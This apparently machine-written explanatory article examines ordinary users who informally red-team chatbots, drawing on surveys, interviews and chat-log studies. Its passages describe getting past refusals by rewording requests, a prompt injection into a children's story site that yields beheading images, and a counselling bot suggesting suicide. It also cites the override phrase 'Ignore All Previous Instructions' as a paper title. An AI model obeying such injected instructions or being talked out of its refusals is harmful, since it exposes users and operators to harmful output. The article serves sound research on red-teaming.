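# Ordinary users as unpaid red teamers of deployed chatbots: who tests, who does not, and what their testing can show

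## What counts as red teaming by ordinary users?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Companies that make chatbots pay people to do it. Some members of the public also do it, unasked and unpaid, often just by typing a question. Early in 2026, one such question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Many chatbots recommended walking because the distance was short and walking saves fuel. Users posted the replies, and others tried the question themselves. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, most reactions came from sceptics who saw proof that the technology was not so intelligent after all, or defenders who blamed the failures on missing details in the question.

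In informal testing, users probe a deployed chatbot (one that the public can already use) on their own initiative, without being recruited, instructed or paid. Probing means sending a message to see whether the chatbot will fail by giving an output it should not, such as a false, biased or harmful answer. Nobody counts the times the chatbot gets it right. In an organised programme, by contrast, someone recruits the testers, sets the tasks, records every attempt and judges the results.

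A question asked as a joke can still reveal a real weakness in a model. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the wrong answers to "salience bias", a tendency to give a stated figure more weight than an unstated requirement. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) supports that reading with a controlled test of seven models. Six preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, and hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving.

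### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" stands for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea to a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for their opponents. The phrase came later. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the American military used it by the 1960s for a team that played the part of the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to look for holes in classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for much the same work.

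Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI knew the term "red teaming" except people who had come from the military or computer security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Attacking earlier machine-learning systems had usually taken technical skill, but a chatbot takes and returns ordinary sentences, so anyone who can read and write can attack one and judge the result.

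The term "red teaming" has lost part of its original meaning. In the military and in computer security, a red team plays the adversary for a client, the side it attacks, and then reports to that client. A person who posts a chatbot's silly answer about a car wash has no client and owes nobody a report.

### What the tester cannot see

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that builds its reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random from the likely ones. The same question can therefore get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich asked each model the car wash question once and then ten more times. In the single round, 42 of the 53 models wrongly chose walking. Over ten rounds, five models were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 were right sometimes, including GPT-5 (seven times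 in ten) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (four in ten). Someone who asked GPT-5 once would most likely have seen no error. Even ten rounds can miss errors, because a model that is right 80% of the time will get all ten right in about one of nine such trials. When 10,000 people answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving, so GPT-5 did about as well as the public.

Whether a model fails can also depend on how it is tested. GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, was right one time in ten in Wunderlich's test, yet in *The Model Says Walk* it correctly favoured driving in all six wordings. Wunderlich's test placed the car wash 50 metres away and made each model pick an answer and give its reasons. *The Model Says Walk* placed it 100 metres away and scored how strongly each model leaned towards one answer. Neither test used a chatbot exactly as the public would.

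Makers also train their models to turn down some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines to do what the user asked. A jailbreak is an attempt, successful or not, to get an output that the chatbot should refuse. It is safer to state success separately, although many people use the word only for attempts that succeed. The model may also have other layers around it, such as hidden instructions from the company that runs the service, or filters that block a message on its way in or a reply on its way out. The user sees only the final text and can seldom tell which layer produced a refusal or let something through.

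Finally, the maker can change any of this without telling anyone. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist quoted by IBM, said that the car wash question no longer worked because it had circulated on Reddit: "It's been learned." She may be right, but the article reports no test of the claim. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist quoted there, attributed the failures mostly to smaller models and to versions with extra "thinking" time switched off. If a reader cannot reproduce a posted failure, the maker may have fixed it, the reader may be using a different version, or the first user may have got a bad answer by chance.

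### Four activities that look alike

People often use "breaking" a chatbot to describe four activities that differ in what the user wants. In deliberate probing, the user wants to find out whether the chatbot will fail. A user who presses on after a refusal wants what the chatbot refused to give. For example, a student might rephrase a request until a tutoring bot gives the solution it had withheld. Other users run into a failure during normal use, and may not notice it. In malicious misuse, the user wants to use harmful output, for example in a phone scam.

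Only deliberate probing is informal testing, though all four can expose the same weakness. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, examined 902 conversations that students and staff in higher education held with 36 chatbots built by educators. On 14 of the 36, some users worked against the builder's intentions. The researchers call this behaviour "adversarial", a term that covers seeking answers, getting the bot to ghostwrite, probing its boundaries, attempting jailbreaks and evading detection. A student who wants the answer to an exercise is not testing the bot, but such students exposed a plain defect, which the researchers found because they had the logs. Of the failures in these conversations, 38% were cases of a bot handing over the answer, and 92% of those came from bots whose instructions already forbade it.

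The same study shows why it is hard to tell which messages count as red teaming. A language model labelled the messages, and a researcher checked a sample. Both had only the wording, so they could not know the sender's purpose. A blunt request for the answer reads the same whether the student is in a hurry or curious about the bot's rules.

People also drift from one activity into another. A user who gets a strange answer by accident and repeats the question to check it has begun to test. Researchers call a similar habit among users of search engines and social media everyday algorithm auditing. In interviews for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), one experienced tester described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in something the tester had never meant to try. None of the interviewees claimed to use chatbots only as an adversary. A prompt posted as a warning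 works just as well for a reader with malicious intentions, and one interviewee had received a complaint about this. Researchers who count testers from chat logs are counting messages that look like tests.

### Does it deserve the name?

The fullest case for calling users' probing "red teaming" comes from the same interviews. Inie and colleagues spoke to 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They started with those most active in online discussions of attacks on language models and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees had no common name for the activity. Six called it "prompt engineering" and only four "red teaming", while others proposed scrying, alchemy or spellcasting. The researchers chose "red teaming" only after the interviews, because of five features they found in them.

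The activity is limit-seeking, in that people test how far a chatbot will go and look especially for outputs its creators did not want. It is non-malicious, since the interviewees described their motives as curiosity, fun and concern about harm. It is manual, since people write the prompts themselves instead of using a program. It is a loose team effort in which people who may never have met borrow, alter and credit one another's prompts. It also takes what the researchers call an "alchemist mindset", a readiness to mix things and see what happens without a theory of why it works.

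Some of these features largely reflect how the researchers chose their interviewees. They looked for people who shared their attacks openly, and they state that a practice kept private would not fit the definition, which helps explain why the sample was sociable and well-meaning. They also acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess crimes to them. They focused on manual work because it interested them. Several interviewees attacked models as part of their jobs, so the five features do not describe only unpaid users. Someone who tries the car wash question at home and tells no one has done informal testing, but not as part of a team effort.

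Other definitions are narrower. Inie and colleagues themselves report a consensus in earlier writing that red teaming needs a target goal. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", usually done by dedicated teams. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating it as a branch of security red teaming and adopting that field's established practices. Majumdar and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which people from different parts of an organisation work together to ask what could go wrong, and a process turns their findings into fixes. They do not count collecting clever "gotcha" moments, which would rule out the car wash question and most of what users post.

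These definitions require both a goal fixed in advance and a procedure that someone follows and records, but testing can meet one requirement without the other. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners, most of them doctoral students in computing, who make or reuse collections of test prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as an open search through an endless space of possible prompts, and only two saw it as detecting harms defined beforehand. But the twenty still measured how often their attacks succeeded. This suggests that users differ from researchers because they keep no record of their testing, not because their goal is open-ended.

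If any probing of a chatbot counts as red teaming, a company required to red-team its product could claim to have done so by releasing it and waiting for complaints. Feffer and colleagues found that even the executive order's wording left open which risks the testing should catch, who should take part and how anyone should report the results, and they doubted that such a vague practice could support regulation. A strict definition, however, directs attention to failures that somebody thought of beforehand, and few people drawing up a list of tasks would have thought of a walk to the car wash. It seems fair to call what users do red teaming, as long as nobody takes that to mean their findings carry the same weight as those of a recorded programme.

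### Who reports, and out of how many

Online kettle reviews illustrate that difference in weight. Reviewers choose themselves, and a customer whose kettle leaked has more reason to write than one whose kettle works. Because of this self-selection, testers may differ from other users in ways that affect what they find. If 40 reviewers complain of a leaking lid, that is good evidence that the lid can leak. To estimate how often it leaks, we also need to know how many kettles the shop sold. If it sold 200, at least one in five leaked, but if it sold 100,000, the complaints amount to one in 2,500, not counting any leaks that customers didn't report.

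A failure rate is the share of attempts of a stated kind in which the chatbot fails. Nobody can compute it without the denominator, which is the number of all such attempts, including those in which nothing went wrong. Someone looking at a screenshot of a bad answer can't tell how many people asked the same question, got a sensible reply and posted nothing.

Even if a company counted every message its self-appointed testers sent, along with every failure, the resulting failure rate would cover only people who chose to test the chatbot. The company would know how often the chatbot fails when people try to make it fail, but not how often it fails people who want a recipe or help with a letter. One tester whom Inie and colleagues interviewed had seen others make a similar mistake. They find a prompt that produces a toxic reply, send it repeatedly, get a toxic reply 12 times in 100, and announce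 that the model is 12% toxic. That 12% is the failure rate for one prompt, which they kept because it had already produced a toxic reply.

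## Who probes chatbots on their own initiative, and why?

People who post a chatbot's mistakes online are easy to find, but researchers have to question a sample of ordinary users to learn how many others try to make a chatbot misbehave and tell nobody. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) came close to doing this with a survey in the United Kingdom in June and July 2024.

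They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in research. Of 3,270 adults who closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, 1,166 (36%) used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week. Of these weekly users, 1,043 completed a longer questionnaire. The researchers then removed those who had rushed, failed a check question or said they did not use chatbots after all, which left 906.

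### How many users push back

Grosse and Ebert asked people whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task. They asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make it output what it had first refused. The questions avoided the term "jailbreaking" because people may attempt it without thinking of it in those terms. Of the 834 people whose answers the paper reports, 114 had tried once and 117 several times, or 28% in total. Elsewhere the researchers put the share at a quarter, which is the figure if all 906 are counted.

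Weekly users made up about a third of the adults in the first sample, so roughly one UK adult in ten had tried this, not counting people who use chatbots less often. Only 351 of the 834 had ever met a refusal, and about two-thirds of those had tried to get round it.

These are attempts that people remembered and were willing to report. Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether the attempts succeeded, and they saw none of the conversations. They counted anyone who had tried, whether that person reworded a request once or spent a weekend on it.

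The 28% figure also isn't the share of users who test chatbots informally. It includes people who only wanted what the chatbot had withheld, and excludes anyone who probes without first being refused, such as someone who asks the car wash question to see whether the chatbot will get it wrong.

Grosse and Ebert had planned to offer two motives for pressing a chatbot after a refusal. Volunteers who tried out a draft of the questionnaire suggested another, exploring what the chatbot can do and where its limits lie. This became the most common answer by a small margin: 129 people chose it, against 121 for fun or entertainment and 120 for getting the information they wanted. So about one regular user in seven had pressed a chatbot after a refusal at least partly to explore it, which is the closest the survey comes to a rate of deliberate probing.

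Of the 231 people who had tried, 65 named two of the three reasons and 38 named all three, so nearly half had more than one. (The paper reports that 191 had a single motive, but the totals add up only if that figure includes the 65 who named two.) Two people wrote in reasons of their own. One was working on a book and wanted a gory scene. The other had been refused and was sure that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly".

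### Men, newcomers and confident users

Of the men in the sample, 32% had tried, compared with 16% of the women. The sample also contained more men, so those who had tried included 168 men and 60 women. Age made no significant difference. People who rated themselves as good with chatbots were more likely to have tried. The newest and longest-standing users were also more likely to have tried than those in between.

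Grosse and Ebert also analyzed several traits together in a regression, a type of statistical model, and found that none reliably predicted who would test a chatbot. They point out that some of the traits overlap, since people who are comfortable with technology tend to be comfortable with chatbots, and this can hide the effect of each. Overlap is a weaker explanation for gender, where the gap is wide, and the paper describes the regression too briefly to show why the gap disappears there. It seems safest to treat the gender gap as a real difference within this sample, with no established cause.

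The 28 enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were even more heavily male. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk. They suggest that women may be less drawn to tinkering with technology for its own sake, as earlier research has found, but they did not test this. The UK survey gives the idea some support, since many more men than women said they used chatbots in their free time out of curiosity or for entertainment. But among people who had pushed back after a refusal, the motives of men and women did not differ significantly.

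People who try to jailbreak chatbots do not seem to be more skilled than those who don't. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in large collections of real conversations were no more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. A simple message can still be clever, so this does not prove that everyone is equally good at jailbreaking, but it is consistent with the idea that anyone can take it up on a whim.

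The UK figures are more than two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the question about refusals since. More recent surveys have measured how many people use chatbots. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half used chatbots and about one in four used them daily. The share using chatbots was well above that of summer 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of its question in between.

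If use in the UK has grown in a similar way, many of today's users started after Grosse and Ebert's survey. These later users may be less curious about chatbots, which would lower the share who push back when a chatbot refuses a request, although the newest users in 2024 were among the most likely to try. Chatbots may also refuse more or less often now, which would change how many people encounter a refusal at all.

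### What enthusiasts say about their motives

Ticking "fun" in a survey explains very little about a person's motives. Inie and colleagues interviewed people in much more depth, though their group was far less typical. They published the journal version of their study in January 2025, two years after the interviews. They recorded nearly 27 hours of conversation and often asked people to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. The group included professors, security testers, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled stock at a cannabis farm.

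Most of them attacked chatbots in their own time, for fun. Much of this began with curiosity. One described starting with a question such as "would it do this?" and then trying one variation after another. Others had larger questions, such as how the technology would affect their own lives. A few artists treated the models as a new medium.

When asked about a purpose, one interviewee replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Some users still test chatbots for fun now that ChatGPT is no longer new. In October 2026, dusoft (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, described "having fun" with a company's support chatbot that had declined to write a story because that was not its job. The user reworded the request to seem part of the job, got a pirate story about the company's products, and posted it with a smiley. David McCarthy, a 34-year-old in San José who runs a group of nearly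 9,000 jailbreakers, is far more committed. According to To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), a Greek newspaper article that draws on a feature in the *Guardian*, he spends most of his time on jailbreak attempts and calls them a constant obsession that he loves.

Many interviewees were also worried, but not all about the same thing. One did not want the public to believe that AI companies had their products under control, and hoped to show that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". This interviewee thought nobody should care whether a chatbot says racist things, while others named the reinforcement of bias as a harm. Several doubted that offensive language, which had drawn most of the press attention, was the most dangerous thing a chatbot could produce.

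Many also mentioned an external reward, the credit they got from others for adding something good to the discussion. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a pop song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales* and estimated that 100,000 people had seen the post. Some already attacked models for a living, and one who did not said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." That person had begun with the question "would it do this?", so curiosity and ambition can motivate the same person.

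The hope of a job was reasonable. To Vima reports that Valen Tagliabue won HackAPrompt, an open contest in which 30,000 people tried to break AI models, and later spent much of 2025 exploring the limits of Claude with its maker, Anthropic. In LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, another Greek account of the *Guardian* feature, Tagliabue says that safety matters more to him than the money. Such a statement is hard to check when the speaker's work depends on it, but Inie and colleagues heard similar things from people who earned nothing.

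### Motives that the interviews miss

Inie and colleagues found interviewees through snowball sampling, in which participants suggest other people to interview. This method is good for reaching a scattered community that has no membership list, but it favors people whom the participants know and find interesting. Someone who teases a chatbot at home and never mentions it had almost no chance of being interviewed.

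The researchers stopped when new interviews no longer changed their list of motives much. That is a sensible way to compile a list, but it doesn't show how common each motive is, and they deliberately gave few counts. In their paper, "most" means more than 14 of the 28 participants, "many" means 7 to 13, and "some" means 4 to 6. Their remark that most probed chatbots for fun describes only these 28 people.

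The two groups may have quite different motives. In the UK survey, about half of the people who had pushed back did so because they wanted the information. Inie and colleagues largely set such ordinary uses aside, so this motive hardly appears in their account. Concern about harm was prominent in the interviews, but Grosse and Ebert did not offer it as an answer in the survey. People could have written it in under "Other", but the two who wrote anything there had different complaints. Some worried users may have ticked "explore boundaries" instead. Still, the survey gives no evidence that concern for the public motivates many ordinary users.

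The interviews also reveal little about bad intentions, which few people would admit to a researcher. LiFO lists safety and curiosity among the motives in the online communities, but also annoyance with the companies' filters and much darker aims. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, says jailbreaking was once a "niche community interest" but now has a division of labour, in which people come across it on the message board 4chan, work on techniques together on Discord and sell things on Telegram. Aliapoulios studies fringe communities because trouble tends to spread from them, so his account, like the interviews, does not represent users in general.

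*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes a different motive. People who suspect that a social media account is really a language model spreading propaganda can send it a message designed to make it reveal that it is one. The paper presents this as a small contribution to peace, because it exposes a false participant in a quarrel without silencing anybody. Its main illustration is a widely circulated screenshot that nobody has verified, so the motive is plausible but its frequency is unknown.

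### What people do when nobody asks them

Surveys and interviews depend on what people say about themselves. Chat logs show what people typed, but researchers have to guess why. The largest attempt to guess users' motives from logs concerns Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019 and presented as a quirky 21-year-old woman. Zo searched more than 80 million pairs of remarks and replies from public forums and picked a reply that seemed to fit, rather than generating one with a large language model.

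A team at Microsoft read the complete logs of 2,000 of the roughly one million people who talked to the chatbot Zo in its first year (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024, *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*). At least three judges read each person's log and chose one main motive from a list of seven. If they disagreed, more judges joined, up to seven in total. They never agreed on a motive for 133 people.

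By this method, 16.7% of users were mainly testing Zo and 16.1% were trolling, meaning they tried to trick it into saying something offensive. Trolls also do informal testing, because they deliberately try to make a chatbot fail. The largest group, at 31%, simply liked to chat.

These percentages leave out the 26% of people who tried Zo briefly and lost interest. With them included, testers and trolls each make up about 12%. The sample was also deliberately balanced, with 500 people from each of four messaging services and a spread of light and heavy users, so the percentages do not apply to the whole million.

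The paper's observation that "Almost all users began as testers" matters more than its percentages. People asked Zo for the capital of India or the answer to 1+1 to find out what it could do. Most then found something they liked and continued with that, or found nothing and left. The 16.7% are those who kept testing without settling on anything else, so on this account the question of who tests is partly a question of who keeps testing. The judges took longer than usual to classify this group because it was hard to distinguish a long trial from the start of another kind of use.

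Research on Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion, suggests the same. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 27 of 59 users had first tried the app out of general interest, curiosity or boredom, and 19 wanted to explore what it and the AI behind it could do. However, people can try out a product without trying to make it fail, and a newcomer who asks a chatbot for a country's capital would usually want the correct answer.

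Trolls exchanged an average of 72 messages and replies with Zo, compared with 60 for testers and 127 for people who wanted companionship. Some trolls worked in groups and posted their findings on 4chan. Microsoft watched Zo's users closely partly because such a group had drawn racist remarks from Zo's predecessor, Tay, which the company took down after 16 hours.

The Korean chatbot Luda, which played a female college student and became widely popular in early 2021, attracted fans who posted screenshots of their conversations. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, took 609 of these from a fan forum, using labels that three Korean speakers had given them for an earlier study. In 300 the user was just chatting. The other 309 had some testing purpose:

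| What the user seemed to be doing | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Technical tests | 109 |
| Raising social controversies to see the reaction | 70 |
| "Taming" Luda or treating it as a dating game | 59 |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 |
| Trying to extract private information | 20 |

The table does not show that half of Luda's users were testers, because it covers only people who joined a fan forum and chose which conversations to post, and a successful trick makes a better post than an ordinary chat. The table is more useful as a list of things people try without instructions. Some of them, such as training a chatbot to be a submissive partner, are unlikely to occur to anyone who thinks of testing as a search for wrong answers.

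The labels for users' purposes are also uncertain. In one conversation, the user learns which university Luda "attends", what it studies and how tall it is. Between two students this would be small talk, but the user posted it under a title announcing that Luda's university and subject had come out, which makes it look more like an attempt to extract private details. Human labellers agreed only moderately well. When Choi and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4, it matched the human label in only 38% of cases and tended to label conversations as tests when people did not. Researchers who use a language model to count the testers in a chat log could therefore greatly overcount them.

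Some people probe chatbots even when they came to do something else. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments, to try to improve their behaviour. The researchers closely analysed 150 of the 553 conversations and found six themes, one of which was trolling. Some participants tried to manipulate or insult the chatbot instead of discussing their comments.

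### Mischief as a way of learning

If most users begin by testing, they may be pressing the buttons to see what happens, as people do with any unfamiliar device. O'Neill (2025) argues in *F*ck Around and Find Out* that mischief can teach people how an AI system works, and that companies and researchers are wrong to see it only as a threat.

The argument grew out of a 2022 experiment in which people taught a simple bot to classify animals. In each round the bot showed three animals, the person silently chose one and gave its category, and the bot guessed which animal the person had chosen. One participant pressed "insect" by mistake when the choices were a pike, a lynx and an earthworm, and the bot guessed the lynx. Puzzled, he stopped teaching and began to give wrong labels on purpose, predicting each time how the bot would err. He came to suspect, correctly, that the bot gave special weight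 to the number of legs. The researchers had accidentally set that weight too high.

Besides making trouble, this participant formed a guess, made a prediction and checked it, and he found a flaw that the bot's designers had missed. But he is one person, and his bot followed a few fixed rules. An odd reply from a modern chatbot may be due to chance, and a user has little hope of tracing it to a single cause. O'Neill presents the idea as work in progress and describes a planned workshop in which beginners would attempt jailbreaks and revise their ideas about how a chatbot works as they went.

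The workshop would use Hacc-Man, an arcade game that Valentim, Falk and Inie (2024) built so that anybody could try jailbreaking. Players choose among six chatbots and might try to talk a car dealer's bot into giving away a car. The game's makers hoped that playing would make people more confident with language models, because players act as intruders trying to outwit the chatbot instead of asking it for help. This was a hypothesis, and they did not measure the effect.

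In the UK survey, people who had tried to get round refusals rated their own skill with chatbots more highly, which is slight evidence for this. They may have gained that skill by trying, or people who already felt skilled may have been more willing to try. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How motive steers the target

People's goals largely determine where they probe a chatbot and when they stop. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees said that the hard part was deciding what to do with a chatbot, and that ideas came immediately once someone supplied a goal.

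Someone who plays with a chatbot wants to be surprised and does not much mind how. Another interviewee asked for a fight between Tom Bombadil, a merry forest-dweller from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax, a Marvel superhero. When that did not work, the interviewee asked for a story in which the two sat in the woods and talked about their feelings. The story ended in manly hugs, and the interviewee said it was much more entertaining than a fight.

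Play can also have a fixed goal, often chosen for its absurdity. Interviewees played games in which they tried to get instructions for raising the dead or turning the world into paper clips, and one set such challenges for friends and family. The pirate story from the support chatbot is another example. It did no obvious damage, and it was funny because it contrasted with the bot's dull job.

Having an audience also affects what people choose to try. One interviewee with a background in improvised comedy saw posting an output and answering the replies as part of the same game. Anyone who plays this way needs results that strangers will understand at a glance. Trolls also had an audience in mind, because they wanted to embarrass Microsoft publicly. According to Brinkman and Grudin, they typically tried Zo on a range of touchy subjects such as drugs, politics and race. When it began to respond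 on one subject, they tried variations on it until they had the worst reply they could get, sometimes calling in others to help.

People who want a particular answer from a chatbot pursue only that answer. A student who presses a tutoring bot for the solution to an exercise doesn't care what else the bot might get wrong, and has no reason to continue once the solution appears. People who use chatbots to write fiction often behave similarly. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story requests in WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to make public in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They grouped near-copies into 24,291 family trees, each starting with one original request.

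Many writers resubmitted the same request with a detail of the plot or a character changed, and in more than 15,000 cases they changed only the wording. Users nearly always revised a request in a new conversation, so the chatbot answered each version without seeing the earlier ones. About 44% of the story requests were sexually explicit or similarly crude, compared with under 9% across the whole collection, and chatbots often refuse such material. The logs do not record why anyone reworded a request. A writer may have been refused or may just have found the story dull. Either way, the effort went into one small area, and nobody was trying to learn about the chatbot.

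People who worry about a particular danger look for proof of it, usually to convince someone else. One interviewee found that users could insert their own instructions into a website that generated illustrated stories for children. The interviewee explained the problem to the people concerned and let them try it, and they soon got the site to produce pictures of beheadings. The interviewee also wanted developers to understand that they should not build some products as long as this kind of attack has no remedy.

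Another interviewee tested a counselling chatbot by telling it about some everyday problems, and it suggested suicide. One such reply is enough to show that the danger exists, so a person who wants to warn others has little reason to find out how often it happens. Two interviewees named a different harm, that a chatbot may work less well for some groups of people than for others. A single screenshot of a bad reply cannot show this, because anybody might have got the same reply.

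## Why do many users never test a chatbot?

About seven in ten of the weekly users in the 2024 UK survey had never tried to get round a refusal. Someone might not test a chatbot for at least four reasons. They may have had no occasion to, because the chatbot has always done what they asked. They may have no interest in where it fails. They may be curious but unwilling to spend the time, face distress or risk losing their account. Or they may not know that an ordinary user can test a chatbot, or that doing so could be useful.

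These explanations lead to different predictions. People who haven't tested a chatbot only because they had no occasion to should start pushing back once it refuses them something, while people who fear a ban should hold off even after repeated refusals. A person can also have several of these reasons at once.

Few studies help distinguish the reasons, because researchers mostly recruit people who already test chatbots or are willing to try. No survey appears to have asked people why they don't test chatbots. The closest is an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), which asked 373 people why they didn't use chatbots at all. Of these, 151 (40.5%) did not know that chatbots existed or could not use them, and 222 (59.5%) preferred not to use them or saw no point. Most of the first group wanted help understanding and using chatbots. Nearly a third of the second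 group had no interest in ever using them.

Some people who never test chatbots may also not know how, while others aren't interested. But the Italian percentages can't be applied to them, because someone who avoids chatbots altogether is very different from someone who uses one every day and never tests it.

### No refusal, no occasion

Most people in the UK survey had no refusals to work around, since 483 of the 834 whose answers Grosse and Ebert report said that a chatbot had never refused them anything. Another 186 had been refused once and 165 several times. Of these 351 people, 231 (66%) had tried to get the output anyway and 107 had not. The paper does not account for the other 13, who may have ticked "I am not sure".

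Of the 603 people who had not clearly tried a jailbreak, four in five had never met a refusal. Only 107 people, 13% of the sample, had definitely had a chance to try one and not taken it. On these figures, most people who don't attempt jailbreaks seem to lack the opportunity.

That reading assumes that the 483 would have behaved like the 351, which is doubtful. Someone who asks a chatbot for gory stories will be refused more often than someone who asks it to tidy up a spreadsheet, and may also be more willing to argue. People who enjoy pushing a chatbot's limits also get refused in the process, so a refusal can be a result of testing as well as a reason for it.

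As a rough calculation, if all 483 had met a refusal and pushed back at the same rate as the others, about 318 more people would have tried, just over half of the 603 abstainers. If they had been only half as likely to push back, the number would be about 159, or roughly a quarter. Having no occasion to push back is therefore a large part of the explanation, but even the generous assumption leaves nearly half of the abstainers unexplained, because many people who meet a refusal accept it.

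Grosse and Ebert did not ask the 107 users why they had accepted the refusal. They may have found it reasonable, found the answer elsewhere or lost interest. Some may not have met a refusal at all. When asked how they had noticed a refusal, 47 people said the chatbot had thrown an error, which could have been a technical fault. Volunteers who tried the draft questionnaire found all four questions about refusals unclear. The researchers rewrote them, but users still had to guess what had happened inside the system to say whether it had "intentionally refused".

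The survey also covered only refusals. Lack of occasion can explain why people don't attempt jailbreaks, but it explains very little about why they don't check for errors or bias, since every answer a chatbot gives is an occasion to do so.

### Never having thought of it

The most direct testimony about not testing chatbots comes from people whom researchers recruited to test them. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans call such a university *jibangdae*, a disparaging word, and many employers and even prospective in-laws look down on their students and graduates. The participants tried to make chatbots express this prejudice.

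One participant, a food researcher, had come to trust AI because it had become better at finding papers, and said afterwards, "In everyday life, I never really have a reason to confront AI". A student who relied heavily on AI had thought of it "only as something that provides help, never as something to be attacked". A third participant had assumed that nobody could get a chatbot to produce harmful language, and was surprised at how smoothly it did.

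None of the 20 participants lacked interest once someone had explained the idea. Many had joined to learn about the hidden dangers of AI, and most knew of these only from news stories about chatbots making things up. After 45 minutes of testing, 14 said they would have liked longer. But all 20 had answered an advertisement, so the sample excluded people with no interest in the subject.

Many users probably eventually lose interest in testing, as most of the people who began by testing Microsoft's chatbot Zo seem to have done. Someone who wanted to know whether a chatbot writes decent emails has little reason to keep testing it once they find that it does.

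People may also not realize that their own knowledge is useful for testing. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 11 people aged 18 to 80 looked for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Ten had never used such a program. They noticed more when they asked for pictures of things they knew, such as their hobbies or places where they had lived. But all except one did this only after the researchers told them to draw on their own lives. These people had already agreed to look for problems and had seen examples. A user at home who has done neither seems even less likely to think of using personal knowledge to test AI.

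Beginners who do test a chatbot may soon give up. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make a shopping chatbot fail, for example by getting it to recommend something dangerous. They succeeded in 4% of attempts on average when working alone, and in 14% with AI tools that suggested messages and pointed out possible failures in the replies. At the lower rate, a casual user who tried a handful of times would most likely find no failures, and could reasonably conclude that the chatbot had none.

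Kim and colleagues' participants did far better, but they had a 20-minute lesson and a set of templates. Even with this help, most struggled at first and improved sharply after their first success. The two studies used different chatbots and looked for different failures, so the difference in success rates does not measure how much the lesson helped.

### What a session of testing costs

Most informal testing takes a few seconds. The Korean study shows what happens when people test seriously and are looking for insults to themselves.

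The 20 participants made 82 attempts in 45-minute sessions. They judged that 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were too ambiguous to call. Attempts averaged nearly seven exchanges with the chatbot, and the longest took 26. On scales from 1 to 10, participants rated their effort at 8.4, the mental demand at 7.0 and their frustration at 5.8. One person asked to stop ten minutes early.

Kim and colleagues also gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress and negative feelings both rose, each by an average about as large as the spread in individual participants' changes, which counts as a large effect. Participants became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities and thought less well of their group's standing, although the second change only just reached statistical significance. Their positive feelings and their opinion of themselves as individuals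 did not change significantly.

Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart. Some felt for a time that personal achievement was out of reach, or that their future might not turn out well. Several took the chatbot's contemptuous replies as the public's honest opinion because the chatbot had learned from what people write. One said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

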